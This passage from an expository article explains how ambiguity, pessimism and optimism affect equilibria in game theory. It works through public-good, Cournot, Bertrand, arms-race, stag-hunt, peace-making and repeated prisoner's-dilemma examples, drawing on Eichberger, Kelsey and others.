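Eichberger and colleagues note that the 2002 proof covers pessimistic Choquet preferences in general, so the theorem does not depend on the neo-additive formula. That formula gives extra weight only to the single worst case, while a player with other pessimistic Choquet preferences may give extra weight to many bad outcomes. The assumption of aggregate externalities matters here because it ranks everything the others might do on one scale from bad to good, and the ranking stays the same whatever the player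 does. Greater pessimism then shifts weight toward the bad end all along the scale.

### Why the direction of the externality does not matter

One can turn a game with a negative externality into a game with a positive one by measuring every action in the opposite direction. A firm's output becomes its restraint, for example, and a country's armament becomes its disarmament. If s′ = −s and t′ = −t, then

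∂u/∂t′ = −∂u/∂t, but ∂²u/∂s′∂t′ = ∂²u/∂s∂t

The externality changes sign, while the two minus signs cancel in the cross-partial. Substitutes therefore remain substitutes, and complements remain complements. Cooperation also means the same behaviour under either description, since it is whatever benefits the other players. Ambiguity raises cooperation with substitutes and lowers it with complements, whichever way the externality runs:

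| | Strategic substitutes | Strategic complements |
|---|---|---|
| **Positive externality** | action rises, more cooperation | action falls, less cooperation |
| **Negative externality** | action falls, more cooperation | action rises, less cooperation |

The published abstract states the theorem with the signs reversed. According to the abstract, when externalities are positive, ambiguity raises the equilibrium action under strategic complements and lowers it under strategic substitutes, with both effects reversed when externalities are negative. The abstract also reports that ambiguity may reduce free-riding and that more uncertainty raises donations to a public good. Donations have a positive externality and are normally strategic substitutes, so this result contradicts the abstract's version of the theorem.

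The later papers confirm that the statement about donations is the correct one. In a 2006 working paper, Eichberger and Kelsey restate their earlier result as a decrease for complements with positive externalities, and they prove a more general theorem in which the effect has the same sign. One sentence in that paper repeats the mistake, but the theorem in the same section contradicts it. Kelsey and le Roux (2016), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Decision-making*, also found that ambiguity had opposite effects for substitutes and complements in laboratory games.

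### Four worked games

In each of the four games below, two players choose actions between 0 and 6. Neither is optimistic, and without ambiguity both choose 4. Each player's marginal benefit changes at a constant rate with the other's action, so a doubtful player behaves as if the other's action were (1 − γ)t + γw, a weighted average of the expected action t and the worst action w.

**A public good.** Two neighbours contribute to something they share. If G is the sum of their contributions, each receives

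u = 12G − G²/2 − s²/2

where s²/2 is the cost of contributing. The marginal benefit is 12 − 2s − t. It falls by one for every unit the neighbour gives, so contributions are substitutes. The worst the neighbour can do is give nothing, which makes the condition for a best response 12 − 2s − (1 − γ)t = 0. Setting s = t gives

s = 12/(3 − γ)

Both neighbours would be best off if each contributed 4.8. Without ambiguity, each contributes only 4, because neither takes account of the benefit to the other. At γ = 0.5, each contributes 4.8, although neither has become more generous. Each underestimates what the other will give and so gives more, which happens to offset the incentive to free-ride. At higher levels of γ they give too much, and above γ = 6/7 both are worse off than they would be without ambiguity.

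**A joint project.** Two partners choose how much effort to put in, and each receives

u = 2s + ½st − s²/2

The marginal benefit is 2 + t/2 − s, which rises with the partner's effort t, so efforts are complements. The worst case is again that the partner does nothing, and the equilibrium effort is

s = 4/(1 + γ)

When both partners put in the same effort, each gets a payoff of 2s, so they would do best if both worked as hard as they could. They already put in too little effort at γ = 0, and pessimism reduces it further.

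**Output in a duopoly.** In Cournot competition, named after the nineteenth-century economist Antoine Augustin Cournot, firms choose how much to produce and the market sets the price. Suppose that one firm produces q, the other produces r, production costs nothing and the price is 12 − q − r. The first firm's profit is

u = q(12 − q − r)

A rival's output lowers the price, so the externality is negative. It also lowers the marginal benefit of producing more, 12 − 2q − r, so outputs are substitutes. The worst case is that the rival produces 6, which gives

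q = (12 − 6γ)/(3 − γ)

Each firm's output falls from 4 towards 3, the amount each would produce if they colluded to maximise joint profit. Each firm's restraint, 6 − q, equals 6/(3 − γ), which is half the formula for the public good. A high price is in effect a public good for the two firms, and each contributes to it by holding back output. Their customers, who are not players in the game, pay a price that rises from 4 towards 6.

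**An arms build-up.** Two countries choose levels of armament a and b, and the first receives

u = 2a + ½ab − a²/2 − 4b

The other country's weapons reduce this payoff but make it more worthwhile to arm, since the marginal benefit is 2 + b/2 − a. Armaments are therefore complements with a negative externality. The worst case is b = 6, and the equilibrium level is

a = (4 + 6γ)/(1 + γ)

When both countries arm equally, each has a payoff of −2a, so both would be best off with no weapons. Fear of the highest possible build-up instead raises their arms levels from 4 towards 5.

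The next table gives each player's equilibrium action and the payoff that results from both players' actions, not the lower payoff that a pessimist expects.

| Game | Action at γ = 0 | Action at γ = 0.5 | Action at γ = 1 | Payoff at γ = 0 | Payoff at γ = 0.5 | Payoff at γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public good | 4 | 4.8 | 6 | 56 | 57.6 | 54 |
| Joint project | 4 | 2.67 | 2 | 8 | 5.33 | 4 |
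| Duopoly output | 4 | 3.6 | 3 | 16 | 17.28 | 18 |
| Arms build-up | 4 | 4.67 | 5 | −8 | −9.33 | −10 |

Players' reactions to each other dampen the effect of pessimism with substitutes and amplify it with complements. At γ = 0.5, a neighbour who expected the other to keep giving 4 would raise her own contribution from 4 to 5. Because the other neighbour also gives more, she raises it only to 4.8. A partner in the joint project who expected the other's effort to stay at 4 would cut his own from 4 to 3. But the other partner cuts back too, so both end up at 2.67.

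The size of the effect also depends on what players regard as the worst case, which the theory does not specify. If each firm in the duopoly thought that its rival might produce as much as 8, output would fall to the collusive level at γ = 0.6 and below it at higher γ. Eichberger and colleagues concede that the choice of best and worst case in their own Cournot model could be called arbitrary, but they argue that their results hold as long as the worst case is a rival output above the Nash equilibrium level and the best case is one below it.

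### Competition in prices

In Bertrand competition, firms choose prices instead of quantities, and they respond to pessimism in the opposite way. Eichberger and colleagues analyse two firms whose products are similar but not identical, so a firm that charges slightly more than its rival keeps some of its customers.

Suppose that a firm charging p sells 12 − 2p + r units when its rival charges r, and that each unit costs 6 to make. A higher price at one firm sends customers to the other, so the externality between the firms is positive. It also makes it more profitable for the other to raise its own price. The products are substitutes in the everyday sense, but the prices are strategic complements. The worst case is a rival that sells at cost, and the equilibrium price is

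p = (24 + 6γ)/(3 + γ)

Ambiguity lowers the price from 8 towards 7.5, although the firms would earn most if both charged 9. Each firm's profit falls from 8 towards 6.75, and customers gain.

Pessimism therefore makes firms compete less aggressively when they choose quantities and more aggressively when they choose prices. This matters for competition policy because regulators tend to suspect collusion when firms produce less than the Cournot model predicts. Eichberger and colleagues suggest that ambiguity aversion could explain such cases when there is no clear evidence of collusion. The two explanations would be hard to distinguish from output alone, since the duopolists' output in the worked example approaches that of a cartel.

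### Optimism

Optimism shifts weight to the other player's most helpful action, so it has the opposite effect. In the four worked games, the formulas for optimists (γ = 0) are the same as those for pessimists, but they change places:

| Game | Action of pessimists (λ = 0) | Action of optimists (γ = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Public good | 12/(3 − γ) | (12 − 6λ)/(3 − λ) |
| Joint project | 4/(1 + γ) | (4 + 6λ)/(1 + λ) |
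| Duopoly output | (12 − 6γ)/(3 − γ) | 12/(3 − λ) |
| Arms build-up | (4 + 6γ)/(1 + γ) | 4/(1 + λ) |

Optimism makes partners work harder and countries arm less, but it makes neighbours give less, because each expects the others to give more. In the duopoly, a completely optimistic firm expects its rival to produce nothing, so it produces the monopoly output of 6. When both firms do this, the price falls to zero and neither earns any revenue.

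Eichberger and Kelsey prove the general result for games with strategic complements and a positive aggregate externality. If any one player becomes more optimistic while the amount of ambiguity stays the same, every player's action in the highest and lowest equilibria rises or stays the same. They had earlier suggested that such attitudes matter in starting a business, speculative research and careers in acting or rock music, where returns are very uncertain.

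The effect of more ambiguity is less predictable when players are partly optimistic and partly pessimistic. In the joint project, partners who put weight γ on the worst case and λ on the best each choose an effort of (4 + 6λ)/(1 + γ + λ). This equals 4, the level without ambiguity, only if λ is twice γ, because the best case is an effort of 6, which is 2 above what each expects, while the worst case is 4 below it. Partners who gave the two cases equal weight would therefore work less as ambiguity grew.

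Optimism can reverse the effect of pessimism in a Cournot duopoly. In the model used by Eichberger and colleagues, the price is 1 minus total output but cannot fall below zero, each unit costs c to make, and the worst case is a price of zero. More pessimism reduces output only if λ is below 3c. Above that level, optimism leads each firm to produce so much that another unit would reduce its revenue even if its rival produced the expected amount. In the worst case, another unit would leave revenue unchanged, so giving that case more weight raises output. Eichberger and colleagues doubt that optimism would often be this strong, but the condition is easy to meet in industries where an extra unit costs almost nothing to make.

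The same paper shows that a firm's owner can profit from hiring a manager who is more optimistic than the owner, under both kinds of competition. In the worked duopoly, a fully optimistic manager produces 6. A rival with no doubts anticipates this and cuts its output to 3, which raises the first firm's profit from 16 to 18 and reduces the rival's to 9. In price competition, an optimistic manager sets a higher price and the rival raises its own, so both firms gain. The strategy works only if the rival can observe the manager's attitude and, at least in the duopoly, does not copy the strategy, because two optimistic managers would oversupply the market.

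### Public goods in large groups

Economists usually expect free-riding to get worse as a group grows. In the standard model, each unit of a public good costs the giver a fixed amount, and people stop giving when one more unit is worth less to them than it costs. That point depends on the total given, regardless of who gave it, so the total does not depend on the number of people. Bailey, Eichberger and Kelsey point out in *Ambiguity and Public Good Provision in Large Societies* (2004) that under this model a society of ten million would provide no more than one person on a desert island. Yet large cities often support public broadcasters through voluntary donations.

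Bailey and colleagues add ambiguity to this model. Each person expects the others to give a certain amount but has the same degree of doubt about every one of them, and considers that any of them might give nothing. For someone who expects two others to give m each, and who gives nothing herself, the value of the public good is

(1 − γ)² × G(2m) + 2γ(1 − γ) × G(m) + γ² × G(0)

where G now stands for the benefit that a person gets from a given total. The three terms cover the cases in which both of the others give, only one does, and neither does.

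Suppose that a total of X is worth 20X − X²/2 to each person and that every unit costs its giver 8. With no ambiguity the total is always 12, since the marginal benefit 20 − X then equals 8. Doubtful members of a group of n act as if each of the others gave only 1 − γ of the expected amount. The total becomes 12n/(1 + (n − 1)(1 − γ)). At γ = 0.2 it grows as follows:

| Number of people | Total with no ambiguity | Total at γ = 0.2 | Efficient total |
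|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 12 | 13.3 | 16 |
| 10 | 12 | 14.6 | 19.2 |
| 1,000 | 12 | 15.0 | 20.0 |

In a larger group, more of the total contribution comes from other people, so more of it is uncertain. Each person still gives less as the group grows, but the total rises. In this example, ambiguity closes only part of the gap between the actual total and the efficient one. The efficient total rises faster because each unit contributed benefits more people.

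Bailey and colleagues prove that ambiguity also reduces the number of equilibria from infinitely many to one. In the standard model, only the total matters, so any division of it among the givers is an equilibrium. Doubtful givers trust their own contribution more than anyone else's, so the two are no longer interchangeable.

The total does not always rise steadily as the group grows. Doubts about many independent people can partly cancel, since it is unlikely that all of them will fail to give. Bailey and colleagues prove that a very large society always provides more than a small one. They also give a condition under which the total rises at every step, and many commonly used benefit functions meet it. In simulations, the total usually rose at every step.

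The explanation assumes that people are as doubtful about each member of a crowd as about a single neighbour. That is questionable for a broadcaster that publishes its income every year, because a donor can be fairly sure of the total without knowing anything about individual donors. Bailey and colleagues expect ambiguity to matter most in one-off appeals where a shortfall would be especially bad, such as disaster relief or saving a work of art for the nation. They also acknowledge that any other theory in which people put extra weight on bad outcomes would predict more giving than Nash equilibrium does. Altruism is the more common explanation for voluntary giving.

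### Where the result does not hold

The derivation compares the marginal benefit of a player's action if the opponent does what she expects with its marginal benefit if he does what she fears. If the cross-partial has the same sign everywhere, that sign settles the comparison. If the sign changes, its value near equilibrium can give the wrong prediction. Suppose that Ann would work 1 hour on a village festival if Ben worked none, 5 hours if he worked 3, and 4 hours if he worked 4. If she expects him to work 4 hours, their efforts look like substitutes, since she would do more if he did slightly less. But every hour he works benefits her, so she fears that he will not turn up at all, and in that case she would work only 1 hour. With γ = 0.5 and the same quadratic costs as in the joint project, she works 2.5 hours, halfway between 4 and 1, so ambiguity has lowered her effort.

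Contributions to a public good are strategic substitutes only if each extra unit is worth less than the one before. A flood wall is of little use until it is nearly finished, so early contributions make later ones more valuable. Contributions are then complements over much of the range, and doubts about how much others will contribute discourage giving.

Differences between players also matter, but mainly with substitutes. Suppose Ann and Ben play the public good game from the worked examples, with γ = 0.9 for Ann and γ = 0.1 for Ben. Ann gives about 5.8. Ben has some doubts about her, which alone would lead him to give more, but he also expects her to give much more than 4, so he gives about 3.4, less than he would if neither had doubts. Eichberger and colleagues explain that in such games the result depends on how far each player's best response shifts relative to the other's. For substitutes,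 Eichberger and Kelsey therefore prove their result only for symmetric equilibria of symmetric games.

With complements, the players' reactions reinforce each other, so the theorem holds even without symmetry. If only Ann is pessimistic in the joint project, with γ = 0.5, she cuts her effort from 4 to about 2.9. Ben has no doubts, but he expects her to do less and cuts his effort to about 3.4. In their later work on optimism, Eichberger and Kelsey also drop the concavity assumption for games with complements.

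Finally, pessimism may have no effect on a player whose best action is already the highest or lowest available. Suppose that each partner in the joint project can put in at most 3 units of effort. Without ambiguity, both would like to put in more, so both choose 3. A little doubt reduces the effort they would like to put in, but they still choose 3 until γ exceeds 1/3. A player with a dominant strategy does not respond to doubts about the others at any level of γ.

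## Choosing between a cooperative and an uncooperative equilibrium

The joint project in the previous section has only one equilibrium, so pessimism lowers the partners' effort gradually. Many games with strategic complements have several equilibria, because each player wants to do a lot if the other does a lot and little if the other does little. In these games, enough pessimism can eliminate the cooperative equilibrium, and enough optimism can eliminate the uncooperative one.

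### The stag hunt

The simplest example is the stag hunt, which goes back to a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Two hunters decide separately whether to hunt stag or hare. They catch a stag only if both hunt it, and each then gets 10. A hunter who goes after a stag alone gets nothing, while a hunter who chooses hare always gets 6.

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 10, 10 | 0, 6 |
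| **Hunt hare** | 6, 0 | 6, 6 |

Hunting stag is the cooperative action because it can only help the other hunter. It is also a strategic complement, since its payoff is 4 higher than that of hunting hare if the other hunts stag and 6 lower if the other does not. There is one Nash equilibrium in which both hunt stag and another in which both hunt hare, and both hunters prefer the first. In a third equilibrium, each hunts stag with probability 0.6.

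If a hunter's estimate gives probability p to the other hunting stag, then hunting stag is worth

10λ + 10(1 − γ − λ)p

If a hunter has no optimism (λ = 0) and expects the other to hunt stag (p = 1), hunting stag is worth 10(1 − γ) to him. At γ = 0.3 this is 7, more than the certain 6 from hare, so mutual stag hunting is still an equilibrium. Once γ exceeds 0.4, stag is worth less than 6, even though he expects the other to hunt it. The only remaining equilibrium is for both to hunt hare, and each gets 6 instead of 10.

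One pessimist is enough to make both players hunt hare. If Ann has γ = 0.5 and Ben has no doubts, she hunts hare. Ben expects her to, so he hunts hare too.

Optimism offsets pessimism only for a hunter who is unsure that the other will hunt stag. When p = 1, λ cancels out, as it does in Chicken, and the limit on γ stays at 0.4. When p is lower, stag is at least as good as hare if

p ≥ (0.6 − λ) / (1 − γ − λ)

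The two weights cancel when λ is 1.5 times γ, because the worst payoff from stag is 6 below the payoff from hare and the best is 4 above it. Optimism can also eliminate the hare equilibrium, because a hunter who expects the other to hunt hare values stag at 10λ, which exceeds the payoff of 6 from hare when λ is above 0.6.

| γ | λ | Lowest p at which stag is worth hunting | What both can hunt in equilibrium |
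|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | stag or hare |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.75 | stag or hare |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | stag or hare |
| 0.5 | 0 | none | hare only |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | none | hare only |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 | stag only |

### Why large ambiguity leaves one equilibrium

When players can choose from a range of actions, ambiguity moves the equilibria before it eliminates any. Suppose that two partners can each put up to 10 hours into a project. One who works s hours while the other works t hours receives

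u = s × h(t) − s²/2

The value of an hour's work, h(t), rises with the partner's hours, t. It equals 1 + t/2 when t is at most 4, 2t − 5 when t is between 4 and 6, and 4 + t/2 when t is above 6. The best response to t is to work h(t) hours. Without ambiguity there are three equilibria, in which both players work 2, 5 or 8 hours and each receives 2, 12.5 or 32, respectively.

The worst a partner can do is work 0 hours, and the best is 10. Since h(0) = 1 and h(10) = 9, a doubtful partner's best response is

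γ + 9λ + (1 − γ − λ) × h(t)

Only the last term depends on what the other partner is expected to do, and its weight shrinks as ambiguity grows. Several equilibria can exist only if, somewhere in the range, an extra hour by one partner makes the other want to add at least an hour. Without ambiguity, the other partner would want to add at most two hours. This maximum falls below one hour when γ + λ exceeds 1/2, and the game then has a single equilibrium whatever the partners' attitude to ambiguity.

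| γ | λ | Equilibrium hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2, 5 or 8 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 1.8, 5.5 or 6.7 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 1.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 5 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 8.75 |

Pure pessimists lose the cooperative equilibrium well before γ reaches 1/2. As γ rises from 0 to 1/6, the highest equilibrium falls from 8 hours to 6. Above 1/6 it disappears, and the partners are left with an equilibrium of about 1.7 hours. A small increase in pessimism can therefore sharply reduce the hours worked by partners who have so far cooperated.

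Eichberger and colleagues prove the general result for two players who choose from a range of actions, with strictly concave payoffs and an externality that is either always positive or always negative. If even one player perceives enough ambiguity, only one equilibrium remains. This holds for strategic substitutes as well as complements. With complements and a positive externality, the remaining equilibrium is above the highest equilibrium without ambiguity if λ is large enough, and below the lowest if γ is large enough. It can also coincide with one of them, as in the stag hunt, where there is no action beyond the two extremes. With a negative externality the positions are reversed, so great pessimism leaves an equilibrium with more of the harmful action.

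Eichberger and Kelsey extend the result to any number of players with finitely many options. They replace concavity with the assumption that each player has a single best action when the others all do as much as possible, and a single best action when they all do as little as possible.

Eichberger and colleagues write in a later version of their paper that more ambiguity reduces several equilibria to one, while the players' attitude to ambiguity moves the equilibrium up or down. Neither is enough to produce an extreme outcome alone. Partners with γ = λ = 0.3 perceive a lot of ambiguity but end up at 5 hours, in the middle. In the stag hunt, if γ + λ is 0.4 or less, both equilibria remain however pessimistic or optimistic the hunters are.

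Eichberger and Kelsey (2007), in *Are the Treasures of Game Theory Ambiguous?*, analyse a game with many equilibria. Two players each choose an effort between 110 and 170, and each receives the lower of the two efforts minus a cost c for every unit of their own effort, where c is between 0 and 1. Without ambiguity, every common level of effort is an equilibrium, because any effort beyond the other player's is wasted. With ambiguity, suppose that both players expect the same effort from each other. An extra unit of effort increases what a player receives only in the best case, which has weight λ, so the perceived gain is λ and the added cost is c. One unit less saves c but reduces what the player receives in every case except the worst, which has weight γ, so the perceived loss is 1 − γ. Only the highest effort is therefore an equilibrium if λ > c, and only the lowest if γ > 1 − c. Otherwise,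 every common level is still an equilibrium.

The same paper includes a game in which pessimism has much less effect. Two players each get 180 if both choose High, 90 if both choose Low, and nothing if their choices differ. One of them also has a safe third option, which does not matter for this point. In the stag hunt, pessimism rules out cooperation because hunting hare is safe. In this game both High and Low can yield nothing, so pessimism alone reduces their values in the same proportion and does not change the choice between them. Optimism favours High, and Low stops being an equilibrium once 2λ + γ exceeds 1. The general result does not cover this game because the direction of the externality depends on a player's own choice. The other player's choice of High helps someone who chose High and hurts someone who chose Low.

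### A model of peace-making

Eichberger and colleagues apply these ideas to two parties in a conflict. Each chooses how much effort to put into making peace, from 0 for none to 1 for full effort. If both make full effort, peace is established and each receives a benefit of 1. Otherwise each receives

ε × (s₁ + s₂)²

where s₁ and s₂ are the two efforts and ε is a positive number below 1/4. Effort costs each party c per unit, partly because leaders who seek peace may face threats from extremists on their own side.

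One party's effort benefits both, so the externality is positive. The benefit grows faster as total effort rises, which makes the efforts strategic complements. It also jumps when both efforts reach 1, from just under 4ε to 1, to reflect the difference between peace and a war of very low intensity. Because of this shape, half-measures are never the best choice, and each party makes either full effort or none:

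| | Other makes full effort | Other makes no effort |
|---|---|---|
| **Full effort** | 1 − c | ε − c |
| **No effort** | ε | 0 |

The entries are the payoffs of the party choosing the row. If c is below ε, full effort is the dominant strategy, and if c is above 1 − ε, no effort is. Ambiguity doesn't change either result. Eichberger and colleagues think values of c between ε and 1 − ε are realistic for conflicts such as those in Northern Ireland and the Middle East, where most people want peace but it is hard to achieve. In this range, it is a Nash equilibrium for both parties to make full effort, and also for neither to make any. Making full effort gains a party 1 − ε − c if the other side does the same, and loses it c − ε if the other side makes no effort.

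Eichberger and colleagues prove that in this range enough optimism leaves peace as the only equilibrium, while enough pessimism leaves only continued conflict. Their proof does not calculate how much is enough, but the limits follow from the payoffs. A party that expects full effort from the other side still makes its own effort if (1 − γ)(1 − ε − c) is at least γ(c − ε). Peace is therefore an equilibrium as long as

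γ ≤ (1 − ε − c) / (1 − 2ε)

In the same way, a party that expects no effort from the other side makes none itself as long as

λ ≤ (c − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

With ε = 0.1, the limits are as follows:

| Cost of effort, c | Highest γ at which peace is an equilibrium | Highest λ at which conflict is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Anything that reduces the harm leaders face for making peace, such as protection from extremists, allows a peace process to survive more distrust. If both weights are within their limits, both the cooperative and the uncooperative equilibrium are possible, and the model does not predict which will occur.

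Optimism on one side can be enough for cooperation. A party whose λ is above its limit makes full effort whatever it expects the other to do, and the other side joins in unless its own γ is too high. In that case, the optimist makes peace overtures alone. With c = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the optimist then gets −0.4 and the pessimist gets 0.1, so the optimist would have done better to make no effort.

As evidence that ambiguity matters in such cases, Eichberger and colleagues quote Garret FitzGerald, a former Irish prime minister. He wrote in 2003 that ambiguity had run through every part of the Northern Ireland peace process and that the process would not have got so far without it. However, several of his examples concern the meaning of a ceasefire and the relationship between Sinn Féin and the IRA. Vague terms can help because each side interprets them in its own way, but that is different from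 being unable to assign probabilities to what the other side will do. The model also leaves out gradual confidence-building, since both parties choose once, at the same time, and partial effort is never worthwhile.

### What ambiguity adds to risk dominance

Game theorists had criteria for choosing between equilibria long before they considered ambiguity. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten distinguished the payoff-dominant equilibrium, which is best for everyone, from the risk-dominant one, which is safer when players are unsure what the others will do. In a symmetric game with two actions, the risk-dominant action is the best response to an opponent who is equally likely to choose either action. In the example above, hunting stag against such an opponent has an expected payoff of 5, which is less than the payoff from hunting hare, so hare is risk-dominant. According to *Jump-starting coordination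 in a stag hunt* (2016), Harsanyi and Selten at first considered the payoff-dominant equilibrium the rational choice, but Harsanyi later came to favour the risk-dominant one.

*p-Dominance and Belief Potential* (Shin, Rob and Morris, 1995) defines a related measure. An equilibrium is p-dominant if each player's part in it is a best response whenever that player gives a probability of at least p to the others playing theirs. The lowest such p is 0.6 for mutual stag hunting and 0.4 for mutual hare hunting. Subtracting these numbers from one gives the limits found above, 0.4 for γ and 0.6 for λ. The test for risk dominance is also a special case of the neo-additive rule, with complete ambiguity and a perfectly balanced attitude, because a hunter with γ = λ = 1/2 values stag at 5 whatever the hunter's probability estimate.

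The theories disagree when attitudes are unbalanced or ambiguity is moderate. In the peace-making model, peace is risk-dominant whenever c is below 1/2, but at c = 0.3 it fails if the parties have γ = 0.8. Risk dominance also depends only on the payoffs, so it gives the same answer for old friends as for strangers. With ambiguity, old friends may be able to hunt stag while strangers facing the same payoffs cannot. Anything that lets players check on each other could then help. *Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games with Planned Actions and Scouting* (2026) presents a model without ambiguity in which hunters get a noisy look at each other's equipment before they set out. This is enough to select an equilibrium, provided either hunter can call off the hunt.

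The extra flexibility makes the theory harder to test, because γ and λ are harder to observe than payoffs. If two hunters both hunt hare, pessimism, risk dominance and an ordinary Nash equilibrium explain their behaviour equally well. To tell these apart, a researcher would need to know what the hunters expect. A hunter who hunts hare despite thinking the other will almost certainly hunt stag is probably not following an ordinary probability estimate. Eichberger and Kelsey suggest that ambiguity may be especially high in games with several equilibria, because other players are harder to predict. This is plausible for strangers who meet once, but less so when one equilibrium is obviously better for everyone or when custom already determines which one people play.

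The theory takes players' attitudes as given, but there are reasons to expect pessimism in games like the stag hunt. In *The Evolutionary Stability of Optimism, Pessimism, and Complete Ignorance*, Schipper (2020) shows that if people copy whoever in their group earned the most, then under some conditions pessimism spreads when actions are complements and optimism spreads when they are substitutes. A hare hunter never earns less than a partner who hunts stag, so hunting hare looks successful even though two hare hunters earn less than two stag hunters. In an experiment reported in *Measuring strategic-uncertainty attitudes* (Bruttel, Bulutay and colleagues, 2022), the median participant was likewise pessimistic in a stag hunt and optimistic in a market-entry game, where actions are substitutes. If people's attitudes vary this way, they work against cooperation in both kinds of game.

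## The prisoner's dilemma, played once and repeatedly

In the stag hunt, cooperating is a best response for a player who is confident enough that the other will cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, it never is. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so defecting strictly dominates cooperating. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect. Each then gets 1, although each would get 3 if both cooperated.

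### A single round

Ambiguity cannot change this result, because a dominated action has a lower worst, best and expected payoff than the action that dominates it. Both actions give their worst payoff when the other player defects and their best when the other player cooperates, and defecting gives the higher payoff in each case.

At every γ and λ, the difference in value between defecting and cooperating is

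γ × (1 − 0) + λ × (4 − 3) + (1 − γ − λ) × 1 = 1

Every Choquet or maxmin player also prefers to defect. If one action's payoff is at least k higher than another's whatever the other player does, its value is at least k higher under both rules, because adding k to all of an action's payoffs adds k to its value, and raising some of them further cannot lower it. Doubts about what the other player will do therefore cannot explain why some people cooperate when the dilemma is played once. Another explanation is needed, such as concern for the other player, which would change the payoffs themselves.

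### Backward induction

Repetition might give players a reason to cooperate, since what one does now may affect what the other does later. Suppose two players play the dilemma twice, see each other's first choice before making the second, and add up their payoffs. Backward induction solves such a game by starting from the last decision. No round follows round two, so both players defect then, whatever happened in round one. Players who foresee this know that cooperating in round one will bring no reward, so they defect in that round too.

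The same reasoning applies to any number of rounds that both players know in advance. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* states that both players defect in every round in every Nash equilibrium of such a game, although real players often cooperate. It also shows that cooperation becomes possible if the players' shared knowledge of the number of rounds is even slightly incomplete.

Backward induction is controversial because it requires players to keep treating each other as rational whatever they have seen. If rational players always defect, a player who has just cooperated is not rational, and it is no longer clear what they will do next. Selten avoided this inconsistency by treating unexpected moves as mistakes by otherwise rational players. Rothe (2011), in *Uncertainty aversion and equilibrium in extensive games*, accepts that this is logically consistent but finds it an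 implausible description of real behaviour.

### Dow and Werlang's two-round example

Dow and Werlang showed that, under their definition of equilibrium, players with ambiguous beliefs can cooperate in round one and defect in round two. According to Rothe, this happens because each player thinks the other will cooperate in round two if, and only if, he himself cooperates in round one. The payoffs and capacity below illustrate Rothe's description and may differ from Dow and Werlang's.

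A strategy in this game is a plan for both rounds. A player who copies does in round two whatever the other did in round one. The table gives a player's total payoff from three plans against three plans of the other player:

| Own plan | Other cooperates, then copies | Other defects, then copies | Other cooperates, then defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, then defect | 3 + 4 = 7 | 0 + 4 = 4 | 3 + 1 = 4 |
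| Cooperate, then copy | 3 + 3 = 6 | 0 + 4 = 4 | 3 + 0 = 3 |
| Defect twice | 4 + 1 = 5 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 4 + 1 = 5 |

Suppose each player is sure that the other will copy in round two but has no idea what the other will do in round one. The capacity of "cooperate, then copy" and "defect, then copy" together is 1, and the capacity of each alone is 0. The Choquet value of a plan is therefore the lower of its payoffs in the first two columns. This value is 4 for both plans that start with cooperation, 2 for defecting twice, and at most 4 for any other plan. Cooperating in round one lowers that round's payoff by 1, but against a player who copies, it raises the payoff from defecting in round two from 1 to 4.

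Under Dow and Werlang's definition, "cooperate, then copy" can be the only plan in the support of these beliefs, because the capacity of all other plans together is 0. This plan is also a best response, so the beliefs form an equilibrium. "Cooperate, then defect" is an equally good response, and it becomes strictly better once a player has seen the other cooperate. If both players cooperate in round one and defect in round two, each gets 4 in total, compared with 2 under backward induction.

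### What the result depends on

This example depends on both ambiguity aversion and the loose definition of support. Cooperating early is worthwhile only because the player expects the other to copy, but copying cooperation in the last round yields 1 less than defecting. A player who gave any weight to the other cooperating first would therefore strictly prefer to defect in round two, and "cooperate, then copy" would not be a best response. The pessimists in the example give that case no weight and value every plan as if the other will defect first, so for them copying in round two is the same as defecting. Under the loose definition, the support of their beliefs still contains only a plan that starts with cooperation.

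Stricter definitions of support rule out the example. Neither copying plan has positive capacity on its own, so the support is empty under Marinacci's definition. Lo's wide support contains both copying plans, and "defect, then copy" is not a best response. The choice of definition already mattered in the 1992 version of Dow and Werlang's paper, which gives two definitions of equilibrium and reports that backward induction breaks down under one of them.

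Rothe gives another version that does not need an unusual support. Each player expects a rational opponent to cooperate and then defect, but gives probability ε to a non-rational opponent who defects and then copies. Cooperating and then defecting pays 4 against either opponent. Defecting twice is worth

5(1 − ε) + 2ε = 5 − 3ε

With these payoffs, cooperating in round one is worthwhile once ε is at least 1/3. A capacity that gives 1 − ε to the expected plan, 0 to the feared one and 1 to the two together produces the same values. Its support contains only the expected plan under both Dow and Werlang's definition and Marinacci's, so this equilibrium holds under either. It does not depend on ambiguity aversion, since an ordinary probability ε has the same effect.

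This equilibrium depends on which plan the players fear. Neo-additive pessimists fear the worst the other player could do, which here is to defect twice. If they expect the other to cooperate and then defect, doing the same is worth 4(1 − γ) + γ = 4 − 3γ. Defecting twice is worth 5(1 − γ) + 2γ = 5 − 3γ, which is always 1 more. Optimism does not help, because the best possible payoff is 7 from cooperating and then defecting, and 8 from defecting twice. The equilibrium therefore requires players to fear specifically that the other will reward cooperation and punish defection, and general pessimism about the other player cannot sustain it.

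### The reputation explanation

In 1982, the economists David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson explained cooperation in repeated dilemmas without assuming ambiguity. In their theory, each player assigns some probability to the other being committed to a particular strategy, such as cooperating first and then copying the opponent's previous move. Let q be the probability that the opponent is committed to this strategy in the two-round game, and suppose that all other opponents cooperate and then defect. Cooperating and then defecting yields an expected 7q + 4(1 − q) = 4 + 3q, while defecting twice yields 5, so cooperating first is at least as good when q is at least 1/3.

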